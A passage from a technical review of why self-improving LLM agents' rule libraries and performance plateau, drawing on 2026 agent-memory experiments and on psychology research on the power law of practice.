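The rate of progress in ordinary hours is βy(1 − y)/t. The factor y speeds the agent up as it solves more, while 1 − y and 1/t slow it down. When β is 1 or less, progress slows from the start, even though every solved part makes the others easier. In that case, the early slowdown comes from the assumption that each level takes much more searching than the last. The researchers did not measure how the amount of searching grows.

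They do list the conditions under which the derivation can fail:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on how much the agent has solved, not on which parts | Bottlenecks and chains of prerequisites cause long plateaus or several separate rises |
| Each part is worth only a little | The score jumps when the agent solves a large part |
| Different tasks reach their halfway points at similar times and advance at similar speeds | The average may still look S-shaped, but its constants describe the mix of tasks |
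| Each level multiplies the search by the same factor, and search effort is proportional to time | The logarithm of time is the wrong scale, for instance if feedback arrives once a day |
| The attainable score stays the same | The ceiling moves during a longer run |

The condition on halfway points matters because an average can hide the state of individual tasks. Suppose an agent has finished half of its tasks and not started the others. The average of y is 0.5, where the formula predicts the fastest growth in log time. But y(1 − y) is zero for every task, so this mechanism would produce no progress.

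*EdgeBench* presents the derivation as one sufficient explanation of the curve. Its main evidence for this mechanism is that uninterrupted runs beat repeated fresh starts. This supports the general idea that progress builds on earlier work, but it does not test the product y(1 − y).

### Different mechanisms, same curve

On the curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.8's scores, each doubling of time roughly halves the share of the attainable score that is still missing. An agent that learns unrelated types of case one by one, each half as common as the last, also halves the share of cases it can't yet handle whenever the number of cases it has seen doubles. The late parts of the two curves have the same shape, even though everything the agent has solved helps with the rest in *EdgeBench*'s account and nothing does in the sampling account.

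Novikov similarly warns that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve alone. A power law can arise because some situations are rare, because a study averages over learners of different speeds, or because an error has many components that each shrink exponentially but at different rates, as in the training of some neural networks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* mentions a proposed mechanism that involves no learning, in which repeated attempts at many tasks can produce a power law if the chances of success vary widely enough from task to task.

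Records of individual cases are more informative than the curve. If new rules become rare only because new types of case do, the agent's late failures should involve types it has never seen. If instead the remaining cases are harder to learn from, it should keep failing on types it has seen many times.

Novikov also acknowledges that his model leaves out transfer, interference and generalisation, because each situation is either mastered or not. This is a serious omission for rule-learning agents. A broad rule, such as the shop's merged rule about items that touch the body, also covers types that the agent has never met, so a library of such rules would stop growing sooner than x(n) predicts. But a new rule can also spoil the handling of other types, as when the rule about the hashtag #NOT misled an agent on other tweets. Novikov's model can represent this interference only as a kind of forgetting,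 because expected coverage falls only if the learner forgets or the conditions change.

If cases fall into fixed groups whose members all need the same answer, Hutter expects his results to carry over to learners that generalise. But he thinks it more plausible that the right grouping depends on how much data the learner has seen, which would change the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies a learner that has to infer several layers of hidden rules from examples. Its curve can be S-shaped, with little gain for a long time and then quick improvement. The number of examples needed before the steep rise grows exponentially with the number of layers. By contrast, the expected yield never rises for an agent that learns unrelated types the first time it sees each one.

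## Experiments on causes inside the agent

A shortage of new types of case cannot explain every slowdown, because the agents in Agent Hospital and Gemma-Forge kept failing on types they had already seen repeatedly. Several experiments from 2026 look for further causes by changing how agents write, test, store and use rules.

These causes can affect the accounting identity in two ways. If an agent writes poor rules, or its test rejects most of them, the yield per case falls and the library stops growing while the agent keeps failing. If the agent stores rules badly or doesn't follow them, its failure rate stays high. Each failure can then produce another rule, so the library usually keeps growing without improving performance.

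### Early and late rules in legal search

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Learn*, built an agent that writes rules for improving searches of Chinese court cases. One rule is to add synonyms for every legal concept in the query. A small language model rewrites the query according to the rules, and a keyword search then looks through 55,192 documents. At each of 500 steps, the agent writes a rule, tests a combination of rules on the same 100 queries, or removes a rule. When it writes a rule, it can see the results of all its earlier trials.

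For the weakest and strongest of their four models, Tao and colleagues scored each rule on its own and grouped the rules by the hundred-step interval in which the agent wrote them. The median and best scores rose and fell between groups, without a steady trend for either model. So the agents did not learn to write better rules, but there is also no sign that they ran out of good ones.

Judging by these scores, the share of rules that pass the test seems to have stayed roughly constant. The scores don't show what share of the rules are duplicates, because a rule can work well alone and still add nothing if the agent already has a similar one.

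Most of the progress came from choosing good combinations of rules. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, based its later trials on better and better combinations, while the weakest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, often returned to poor ones. On 700 new queries, gpt-oss-120b's final combination found 61.6% of the relevant cases, averaged over result lists of five lengths. The search found 58.7% without any rules and 60.5% with three rules written by people. Picking the three best rules from several rounds of writing gave 60.9%, so the 500 steps of trial and error added 0.7 points.

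The size of the final library depended heavily on the model. The agents had instructions to keep about six rules. They kept 5.8 on average with gpt-oss-120b and 37.8 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The gpt-oss-120b agent sometimes deleted rules that were nearly as good as the best ones it kept.

### Failures that no rule can fix

Giving an agent more information about its own rule-writing did not reliably help in another experiment either. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on ACE, a method in which an agent adds lessons to a growing "playbook". Hu gave the component that writes the playbook its own memory so that it could improve from task to task. Neither of two versions reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. With a smaller model, the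 version with memory wrote a much larger playbook and performed worse.

Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tasks, but it did not consistently outperform agents that did not learn. To see what an agent could have learned there, Hu examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed a confirmed mistake by the agent. In the other 39, an agent that trusted its score would have looked for a lesson when there may have been nothing to learn. Because Hu selected tasks with frequent failures, these counts are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

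Failures the agent cannot prevent lower the share of failures that produce a rule, and they matter more as the agent improves. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks have faulty scoring and count as failures whatever it does. When the agent fails 40% of all tasks, it can learn from 88% of its failures. When it fails 10%, it can learn from only half of them, although it writes rules as well as before. When it fails 5%, every failure comes from faulty scoring, so it can learn from none of them.

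### Tests on look-alike cases

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, added single lessons to an agent's prompt to look for harm that a retest on the original case misses. Many lessons improved the agent's results on new cases of the same kind but worsened them on similar-looking cases that needed different treatment. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. In the online shop, a rule to refuse all opened headphones would help with the next in-ear pair but wrongly reject over-ear ones.

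They therefore built a stricter test. Each candidate rule has to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how a program can check the result. The agent then attempts three sets of tasks with and without the rule:

| Tasks | Number | Condition for keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|
| New cases that the rule should help with | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points out of 100 |
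| Cases chosen to expose an overly broad rule | 16 | At most 5% failures |
| Cases the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss of at most 1 point |

A failure in the second row means the score drops or the expected effect does not appear. If a rule helps but fails on a recognisable group of cases, the agent may narrow the rule once and test it again.

The second condition is strict, since a single failure in 16 tasks (6.25%) exceeds the limit if the agent attempts each task once. A rule that does harm in 10% of look-alike cases would still pass about 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16), while a rule that does harm in only 2% of them would fail 28% of the time.

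In one run, 104 of 380 candidate rules passed the test. It rejected another 101 that had improved results on the new cases by enough. Those 101 rules failed on an average of 23% of the look-alike cases, compared with 1.3% for the rules that passed. A test that required only improvement would have accepted at least 205 rules, about half of them risky. In the accounting identity, the stricter test lowers the share of rules that pass from at least 54% to 27%, roughly halving the yield.

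Slower growth is a good sign here, because the agent does better with this smaller library. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, it succeeded 39.8% of the time with the full test and 37.4% without the look-alike cases. Leaving these cases out also raised the share of harmful rules in its library from 3.6% to 10.6%.

However, testing each candidate takes up to 80 attempts. The agent may propose three candidates after a task, so learning from one task can take 240 attempts at other tasks. The counts also cover a whole run, so they better explain why the yield is low than why it falls.

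### How many guidelines an agent can use

The IBM paper *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* examines what happens after rules enter the library. Of the 290 lessons behind its agent's 191 guidelines, 228 came from successes and 62 from failures, so a falling failure rate could not have slowed this library's growth much. Merging had a larger effect, since 34% of the lessons were duplicates.

The team then gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 different numbers of guidelines and tested it on 168 new AppWorld tasks:

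| Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 134 (79.8%) |
| 12, from a model's short summary of the lessons | 139 (82.7%) |
| 19 | 141 (83.9%) |
| 47, each based on at least two lessons | 144 (85.7%) |
| All 191 | 150 (89.3%) |

The 47 guidelines with the most support added ten solved tasks, or about one for every five guidelines. The other 144, each based on a single lesson, added six, or one for every 24, as expected if they deal with rarer situations. They still provided more than a third of the gain, and the short summary had lost most of it. The IBM team treats differences below about five tasks as noise, so the six added tasks are only just enough to count.

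More guidelines did not help every model. The weaker gpt-oss-120b solved 67 tasks without guidelines, 93 with about 29 selected ones and 86 with all 199 of its own. The team chose the best of four set-ups using the test tasks, which slightly inflates the 93. Still, the roughly 170 additional guidelines seem to have done more harm than good. If such an agent always reads its whole library, its performance can level off or fall even while the library is gaining good rules.

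Frequent lessons can also be wrong. Several of DeepSeek's lessons merged into a guideline to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without guidelines. It passed again only after the team rewrote the guideline by hand.

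### The utility problem

Researchers had met a similar difficulty in the 1980s. In explanation-based learning, a program solved a problem, worked out why the solution was right and generalised that explanation into a rule for later problems. Such rules reduced search, but the program had to check whether each one applied to every new problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) pointed out in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that the rules must save more time than the checks take. Minton (1988) reported in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that they often did not, which became known as the utility problem. His program therefore estimated how much time its own rules saved and how much time it took to check them.

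The condition fits into one line. If a rule applies to a share p of all cases, saves s units of work when it applies and costs m units to check each time, then

**average saving per case = p × s − m**

Rules for rare cases have a small p and can easily make the program slower. Suppose a check takes one unit of time and a rule saves 1,000 units when it applies. The rule then saves time overall only if more than one case in 1,000 needs it. With frequencies proportional to 1/k², as in the earlier shop example, this is true of the 24 most common types. Every rule for a rarer type slows the program down, even if the rule is correct.

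A single rule can also slow an agent greatly. Tambe and Newell (1988), in *Some Chunks Are Expensive*, studied Soar, a program meant as a basis for general intelligence, which stored what it had learned as rules called chunks. Chunks reduced the number of steps Soar needed, but some took so long to match that each step became much slower. In severe cases, the whole run took longer than before. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, proposed limiting the language of Soar's chunks so that none could take long to match. This does not address the combined matching time of many fast rules, which *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* treats as a separate part of the utility problem.

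Today's agents can avoid most of this overhead by searching for a few relevant rules instead of reading the whole library. With all 191 guidelines, the DeepSeek agent used 78% more tokens per task. The overhead m can also include mistakes, when an irrelevant rule distracts the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the drop from 93 to 86 solved tasks works out to about one lost task for every 4,000 times the model read an additional guideline. The harm per reading is tiny, but it can still outweigh the benefit of a rule for a rare situation, because such a rule seldom helps.

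### One set of records, three schedules

Many agents keep rewriting their existing notes as new cases come in, as well as adding rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effect of this by giving models the same records on three schedules. The records showed experts doing six types of household chore in ALFWorld, with 128 examples of each type. The model either wrote its notes from all the records at once, wrote a separate set of notes for each type of chore, or received the records in batches and updated its notes after each batch.

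Of the three schedules, separate notes for each type worked best, and notes from batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes from a single pass. All three schedules had the same experience to draw on, so the difference must come from how the model turned it into notes.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They chose 19 puzzles the model had solved without notes, then let it write notes while looking at the correct solutions. It still solved all 19 when it wrote from all the solutions at once, even after refreshing the notes 50 times. When it instead updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds.

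The paper repeats this with 33 puzzles and ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. One round did little harm, so most of the damage came from repeating the updates. The paper also reports that the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs without notes, but only 20 after ten rounds of updates. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the set included only puzzles the model could solve without notes.

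To find out which part of the updating does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or change:

| What the model does with new records | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but does not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
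| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

The main problem seems to be that early mistakes influence everything the model writes later. Forbidding rewriting recovers only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first row and the last, while hiding the old notes as well recovers another 20. These figures suggest that the paper is wrong to conclude that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Being able to delete notes also helps a good deal. The model loses the remaining 6.6 points as soon as it first turns a record into a note.

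This can make a learning curve turn downwards. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 batches of four records and then fell until the test ended at batch 100. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with notes from 8 examples and 20% with notes from 128, which was no better than without notes. In one such set of notes, a single entry repeatedly led the agent to open the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Removing that entry raised the success rate.

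More capable agents had the same trouble when they managed their own notes:

| Model | Without notes | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several measurements, so some of the later decline is probably chance. But three of the four models ended up no better than they had been without notes. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so longer prompts do not explain the decline.

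These results are hard to reconcile with those for Hippo, which did better when it could revise and delete entries. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a note applies, whereas Hippo records those conditions explicitly. This may explain the different results, though nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

In the accounting identity, faulty notes raise the failure rate again. The agent then has more failures to learn from and may write more rules, so a steadily growing library can be a symptom of faulty notes.

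### Errors that return through stored rules

Deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. Suppose the shop's agent has a rule to refund all shipping costs, follows it for a week and keeps records of what it did. A supervisor then deletes the rule. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it finds dozens of shipping refunds and may write the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

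Their remedy is to keep the records and throw away the rules. For each task, their agent looks up similar records, writes advice from them if that seems worthwhile, and discards the advice afterwards. They compared this with other kinds of memory, using three models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. After ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, the average success rates on new tasks were:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
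|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Rules and records | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Stored rules were better than nothing, but adding them to the records lowered the average. In a more direct comparison, two versions of the agent wrote advice in the same way, and only one of them stored it for later tasks:

| Model and environment | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
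|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing the advice did harm, especially to the weaker model. It is much weaker evidence that errors led to more errors, since stored advice can also do harm simply because it doesn't suit a later task.

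To test whether harmful rules lead to more harmful rules, Wang and colleagues flagged every rule whose use was associated with a success rate at least five percentage points lower. In most of the six settings, rules that the agent wrote from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because both the old and new rules would appear alongside failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only an association.

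In another experiment, GPT-5.5 screened new rules before an agent stored them, to keep only the good ones. The agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to an agent with temporary advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that improve a poor memory can apparently make a better one worse.

Errors that return would affect the identity in the same way as faulty notes. The failure rate would stay high, and the agent would keep writing rules about mistakes its own rules caused.

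### Rules that agents ignore

A stored rule can also have no effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with what agents had stored. They used four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. In some runs they scrambled the records of earlier tasks or swapped them for unrelated ones. In others they corrupted the written lessons or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols.

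On most tasks, agents did clearly worse with damaged records. Damaged lessons made little difference. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, and removing them lowered success on all four types of WebArena task, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols hardly lowered it. Some of the improvement that Ouyang and colleagues measured with this system may therefore come from having a block of text where the lessons go, whatever it contains.

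Zhao and colleagues found several reasons why the lessons have little effect. Many are too vague to change what an agent does. The models also respond mainly to the latest steps of the current task. In Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low throughout the model on a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. On factual questions, the models can often answer correctly without the lessons. When symbols replaced the lessons, Qwen3-32B answered 64 of 100 questions correctly on one benchmark and 45 on another, compared with 62 and 48 with the real lessons. Larger models were no more sensitive to the lessons than smaller ones.

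But agents do follow some rules. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next correct and incorrect versions of short instructions for 30 AppWorld tasks. It solved about 12 tasks with the correct instructions, 6 with the incorrect ones and 7 with none. The guideline about page limits also changed what the DeepSeek agent did. Both cases involved precise instructions for using an app, whereas many of the lessons Zhao and colleagues tested were general advice. Whether an agent follows a rule probably depends a lot on how specific the rule is, although 30 tasks are too few to be sure.

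When an agent ignores the rules in its library, the library can stop growing and stop being useful. The agent keeps failing on the same types of case and writing much the same lessons, which the duplicate check discards. A plot of library size then looks the same as it would for an agent that has learned everything there is to learn.

### Rules that go out of date

A rule that is right when the agent writes it can become wrong later. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days every December, a rule about late returns that is correct in October will mislead the agent in December. If the agent then deletes the rule, it has to relearn it in January.

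Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, most of them at Amazon, studied this problem with share prices. Their agent looked at a chart of the previous 20 days and predicted how the price would move over the next five. It learned from five large technology stocks between 2013 and 2016, and they tested it on 2017. They compared ways of managing the rules it had learned:

| Treatment of rules | Correct direction | Largest loss from a peak |
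|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% | 34.5% |
| Keep every rule | 46.3% | 35.2% |
| Score rules and rewrite them | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| Log each rule's results and switch off failing rules | 56.5% | 13.0% |

In the last version, the agent keeps a record of every rule, including those it has switched off, and writes strategies for choosing between conflicting rules. The gap between the number of rules it had ever written and the number still in use kept growing, so counting only active rules would have missed part of what it was learning.

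The comparison shows that unmanaged rules can be worse than none, but it doesn't prove that age made them bad. Some may have been wrong from the start, since five-day price movements are mostly noise. Testing the rules on unused days from 2013 to 2016 would separate the two explanations. The market also rose for most of the period, but the comparison doesn't include a simple forecaster that always predicts a rise.

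Changing conditions affect the identity differently from the other causes because they can make the yield per case rise again after a long plateau. When old rules stop working, the agent fails more often and has no valid rules for the new failures.

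## How practice slows in people

Psychologists have mostly measured how people improve with practice by timing them. In a typical experiment, someone repeats a task they can already do correctly and gradually gets faster. The curve of their times shows how fluently they use what they know, so it can keep falling long after they have learned what to do. The size of an agent's rule library instead shows how much the agent has written down.

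### The power law of practice

The best-known formula for these curves is the power law of practice:

**T = A + B·N^(−α)**

T is the time a person needs on attempt N. A is the time practice cannot remove, B is the time practice can remove, and α determines how fast it shrinks.

Suppose a packer at the online shop needs 60 seconds for her first box, with α = 0.4 and A = 0. Each doubling of practice multiplies her time by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, a cut of 24%. She needs 45 seconds for the second box, 34 for the fourth and 26 for the eighth.

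| Box | Time | Saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 seconds | – |
| 10 | 23.9 seconds | 36.1 seconds |
| 100 | 9.5 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.8 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Nobody can pack a box in 3.8 seconds, so the formula needs the constant A. If 10 of the original 60 seconds are unavoidable, the thousandth box takes 13.2 seconds.

Snoddy found the first power law of this kind in 1926, in the errors people made when they traced a figure they could see only in a mirror. Crossman made the law famous in 1959 with a study of cigar makers that many textbooks retell. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, went back to his article and thesis. The cigar makers were ten women with different amounts of experience who operated machines in a factory. The more experienced women worked faster, and the trend continued, very slightly, beyond ten million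 cigars.

The study compares different workers at different stages, which is an obvious weakness. If slow workers tended to leave the factory, the experienced ones would be faster on average even if nobody improved. But Crossman found the same pattern in other researchers' data on card sorting, adding digits, learning mazes and operating a lathe.

Seibel's 1963 experiment avoids this problem because he followed people through very long practice. Each person faced ten lights and ten buttons and had to press the buttons that matched the lit lights. There are 1,023 possible combinations with at least one light on. The published curve covers 76,725 trials, enough to see every combination 75 times, and the power law describes it well.

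Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) then compared formulas on data from 15 experiments, ranging from motor skills to problem solving. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that the power law fitted better than an exponential curve in all 15. Psychologists came to treat the power law as a law of behaviour and designed several theories of learning to reproduce it.

### How averaging can create a power law

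Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each data set over its participants before fitting the curves. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, fitted curves separately for each person and condition in 17 data sets, covering tasks such as mental arithmetic, visual search, counting and motor learning. For most people and conditions, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law.

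On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still remove. On a power curve, that fraction shrinks, and is about α/N on attempt N. The packer with α = 0.4 would remove about 4% of that time around her tenth box and 0.04% around her thousandth. Gains shrink on both curves because there is less time left to remove, but a power curve implies that people also get worse at learning from each attempt.

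An average of exponential curves can look like a power law because people learn at different speeds. Suppose each person's remaining excess time shrinks as e^(−rt), where t is the number of attempts and r is that person's learning rate. Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with density proportional to r^(α−1)·e^(−r/b). Averaging over everyone gives

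**∫ e^(−rt) · r^(α−1) · e^(−r/b) dr / (Γ(α)·b^α) = (1 + bt)^(−α)**

Γ(α)·b^α is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The two exponentials under the integral combine into e^(−r(1/b + t)), so the integral equals this constant with 1/b replaced by 1/b + t. Dividing the integral by the constant gives (1 + bt)^(−α), which is a power law even though no individual in the group follows one. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* recommends this form with b = 1 for probabilities, because a plain power of t can exceed 1 early in practice.

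Here are the numbers for α = 1 and b = 0.1. The slow learner in the table is slower than nine people in ten:

| Attempts | Excess time left, median learner | Excess time left, slow learner | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 73% | 25% |
| 70 | 0.8% | 48% | 12.5% |

After 70 attempts the median learner has almost finished improving, and slow learners account for nearly all of the remaining gap. The average therefore improves more and more slowly, even though each person keeps closing the same fraction of their own remaining gap with each attempt.

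The power law for rule-learning agents arises from the same mathematics, but the average is over common and rare types of case instead of fast and slow learners.

In *Snoddy (1926) revisited*, Stratton, Liu and colleagues (2007) repeated the oldest of these experiments. Sixteen adults practised tracing over five days, with either a normal or a reversed view, and returned after a week and again after a month. An exponential best fitted the individual curves, although a power law was the best fit for the group average. They also found some evidence of two separate processes, a fast one that was mostly warming up and a slow one that lasted.

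### The power law after 2000

The exponential could have fit the data better without being a better description of how practice slows. One formula can fit more curve shapes than another, even when both have the same number of adjustable constants. People also sometimes improve slowly at first, which counts heavily against a power law because a power law drops fastest at the start.

Evans and colleagues, three of whom had written the 2000 paper, reanalysed the same 17 data sets to deal with both problems. They used a measure that penalises flexible formulas, and gave both curves an optional delay before fast learning starts. The delayed exponential is

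**T = A + B·(τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))**

If the delay τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential. Otherwise it is a falling logistic curve, with a slow start. These were the best formulas:

| Formula | Data sets in which it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 |
| Delayed exponential | 11 |
| Power law | 0 |
| Delayed power law | 2 |

Both exceptions were mental arithmetic tasks, and in one of them the delayed exponential did almost as well. The power law also gave implausible estimates. For one person learning a complex sequence of key presses, it put the first attempt at 15.9 seconds and the eventual time at 0.11 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to type the sequence. The exponential put them at 6.3 and 1.71 seconds.

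This is strong evidence that the ordinary power law does not describe how one person speeds up on one simple task, but it is weaker evidence about whole jobs. Evans and colleagues fitted different test items separately because mixing them can distort the curve. A packer uses dozens of small skills that she learns at different speeds, so her overall time could follow a power law even if each skill follows an exponential. A manager predicting a packing team's output also needs the group average, which the power law may fit well.

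### Why practice has diminishing returns

Crossman's own explanation was trial and error. A worker tries slightly different ways of doing a task, more or less at random, and keeps those that save time. The better her current method, the less likely the next variation is to beat it. If all attempts are independent draws from the same set of methods, the n-th attempt is the best so far with probability 1/n. On average, she then sets a new best about three times in her first 10 attempts (counting the first), about twice in the next 90 and about twice in the next 900.

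Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a random search of this kind 2,000 times. A power law and an exponential each explained more than 99% of the variation in how often improvements came. So the finding that individual curves are exponential doesn't refute Crossman's explanation, but a good fit to either curve is only weak evidence for it.

In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed a different mechanism. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to handle as one unit, such as the letters of a familiar word. They assumed that handling one chunk takes less time than handling its parts, that people form chunks at a constant average rate, and that large patterns recur less often than small ones.

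In Seibel's task, a particular state of one light comes up in about half of all trials, a particular state of three lights in about one in eight, and a particular state of all ten in one trial in 1,023. Small chunks are therefore useful almost immediately. A chunk for all ten saves much more time when it applies, but the person may not see that combination again for a thousand trials, so improvement slows even though the person forms chunks as quickly as ever.

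Rosenbloom and Newell turned the theory into a program. They estimated that a trial takes 13 steps plus 31 for each pattern the program handles, so five lights take 168 steps one at a time and 44 as a single chunk. A simplified version of the program produced a power law over 72,633 simulated trials, while the full version ran for only nine trials with five lights. If the program formed every chunk it could, it would master the whole task within three or four passes through the 1,023 combinations, so they let it form a chunk at only one opportunity in a hundred. The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law, but it doesn't show that people learn this way.

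Experiments on typing provide more direct evidence that people form chunks. Yamaguchi and Logan asked skilled typists to type words and nonwords while they held other material in memory. The typists formed lasting chunks when the same material came up in six trials in a row. The timing of repetitions may therefore matter as well as their number, but timing is not part of the simple version of the theory.

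Logan's instance theory, from 1988, explains the speed-up without any larger units. A beginner works out each answer step by step, and every solution leaves a separate memory. When the same problem returns, all of these memories race each other and the slow calculation, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. More memories make a fast winner more likely. Suppose the chance that one memory takes longer than t is e^(−(t/s)^c), where s sets the typical time and c the spread. The chance that all N memories take longer is this probability to the power of N:

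**e^(−N(t/s)^c) = e^(−(t/(s·N^(−1/c)))^c)**

The winning time has the same distribution with s multiplied by N^(−1/c), so it falls as a power of practice. If c is 2.5, the exponent is 0.4, as in the packing example. Each attempt adds one memory, but the newest of N memories has only a 1 in N chance of winning the race.

Evans and colleagues think instance theory should be re-evaluated in light of their results, because it predicts a power law for each individual. They add that a gradual switch from calculating to remembering can explain the slow start that many people show, so part of the theory may still hold.

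In both chunking and instance theory, people add knowledge at a steady rate while the benefit of each addition falls, so a flattening performance curve is not evidence that someone has stopped learning. The pattern in Agent Hospital was nearly the reverse, with the number of new rules per patient falling.

Other theories concern how knowledge changes form. Fitts and Posner divided skill learning into a stage of deliberate control, a stage of tuning, and a stage that needs little conscious control. Anderson (1982) proposed a more exact mechanism for this, which he discussed mainly for geometry proofs. A learner starts with facts and has to interpret them at every step. Practice then compiles these facts into procedures, "if …, then …" rules that the mind carries out directly.

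A new shop clerk handling a return of earphones recalls the policy on hygiene products, asks herself whether it covers earphones, looks for the seal and then decides. In Anderson's theory, two processes shorten this routine. One builds the facts into the procedure, so she no longer has to recall the policy. The other merges several steps into one, so she refuses the return as soon as she sees a broken seal on a box of earphones. Later learning strengthens the procedure and adjusts how widely she applies it.

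Compiling saves the clerk a lot of time at first because it removes whole steps. Once she has a single procedure, she can get faster only by strengthening and adjusting it, which saves less time. Anderson estimates that people need at least 100 hours to become reasonably good at any significant cognitive skill. An agent that reads its rules from a prompt never gets past the first stage, because it has to interpret the text again for every case.

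### Plateaus and changes of method

Improvement does not always slow smoothly. In the 1890s, Bryan and Harter tested people who were learning to receive telegraph messages and found plateaus, periods of little or no progress followed by faster improvement. Their explanation, as Novikov summarises it, was that learners were reorganising the skill during these plateaus, moving from hearing single letters to hearing words and then phrases. A researcher who stopped measuring during a plateau could have mistaken it for the learner's limit.

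Later researchers often failed to find plateaus. According to Evans and colleagues, plateaus tend to disappear in experiments that allow rests and teach the best method from the start. This suggests that many plateaus come from tiredness or a poor method rather than a necessary stage of learning. Averaging can also produce a false plateau if some learners or some parts of a skill improve early and others late.

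*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) describes a long series of attempts at a simple assembly task. Performance followed the power law only roughly, with slumps and breakthroughs around the curve. A close analysis of one slump traced it to a mismatch between the person's skill and their surroundings. For example, a packer who has sped up may find that the tape dispenser, which was well placed for her old movements, is now in the way. She has to rearrange the table before she can get faster.

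The largest study of individual curves is *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015). It uses records from Lumosity, a website with short cognitive exercises, such as deciding whether a symbol matches the previous one or listing words that begin with three given letters. The data consist of 25,280 curves from 22,460 people, and each curve covers 500 rounds of one exercise.

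The average curve for each of the four exercises closely followed a single power law, with an R² above 0.99. For individual people, a sequence of separate power laws fitted significantly better than a single one. When people shifted from one power law to the next, their scores usually dropped briefly and then rose above the old level. Donner and Hardy interpret each shift as a change of method, with gradual improvement within each method and a temporary drop in performance after switching. Older people shifted less often.

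The procedure for detecting breaks wrongly found one in 18% of smooth artificial curves and missed the breaks in 22% of curves that had them. In a test on 1,000 real curves, a less strict version reduced the error in predicting later scores by about 4.5% compared with a single power law. So breaks probably exist, but ignoring them makes the average forecast only slightly less accurate. The records also don't show what method anyone was using, and some breaks may come from a new computer or a long holiday.

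Other evidence that people change methods comes from problems such as "F + 9 = O", which people first check by counting through the alphabet. With practice, they start to remember the answer instead. Evans and colleagues examined one such experiment, by Rickard, and found sudden improvements in 71% of the practice series. In about half of all series, people occasionally went back to counting after they had started remembering answers, and even the delayed exponential fit these series poorly.

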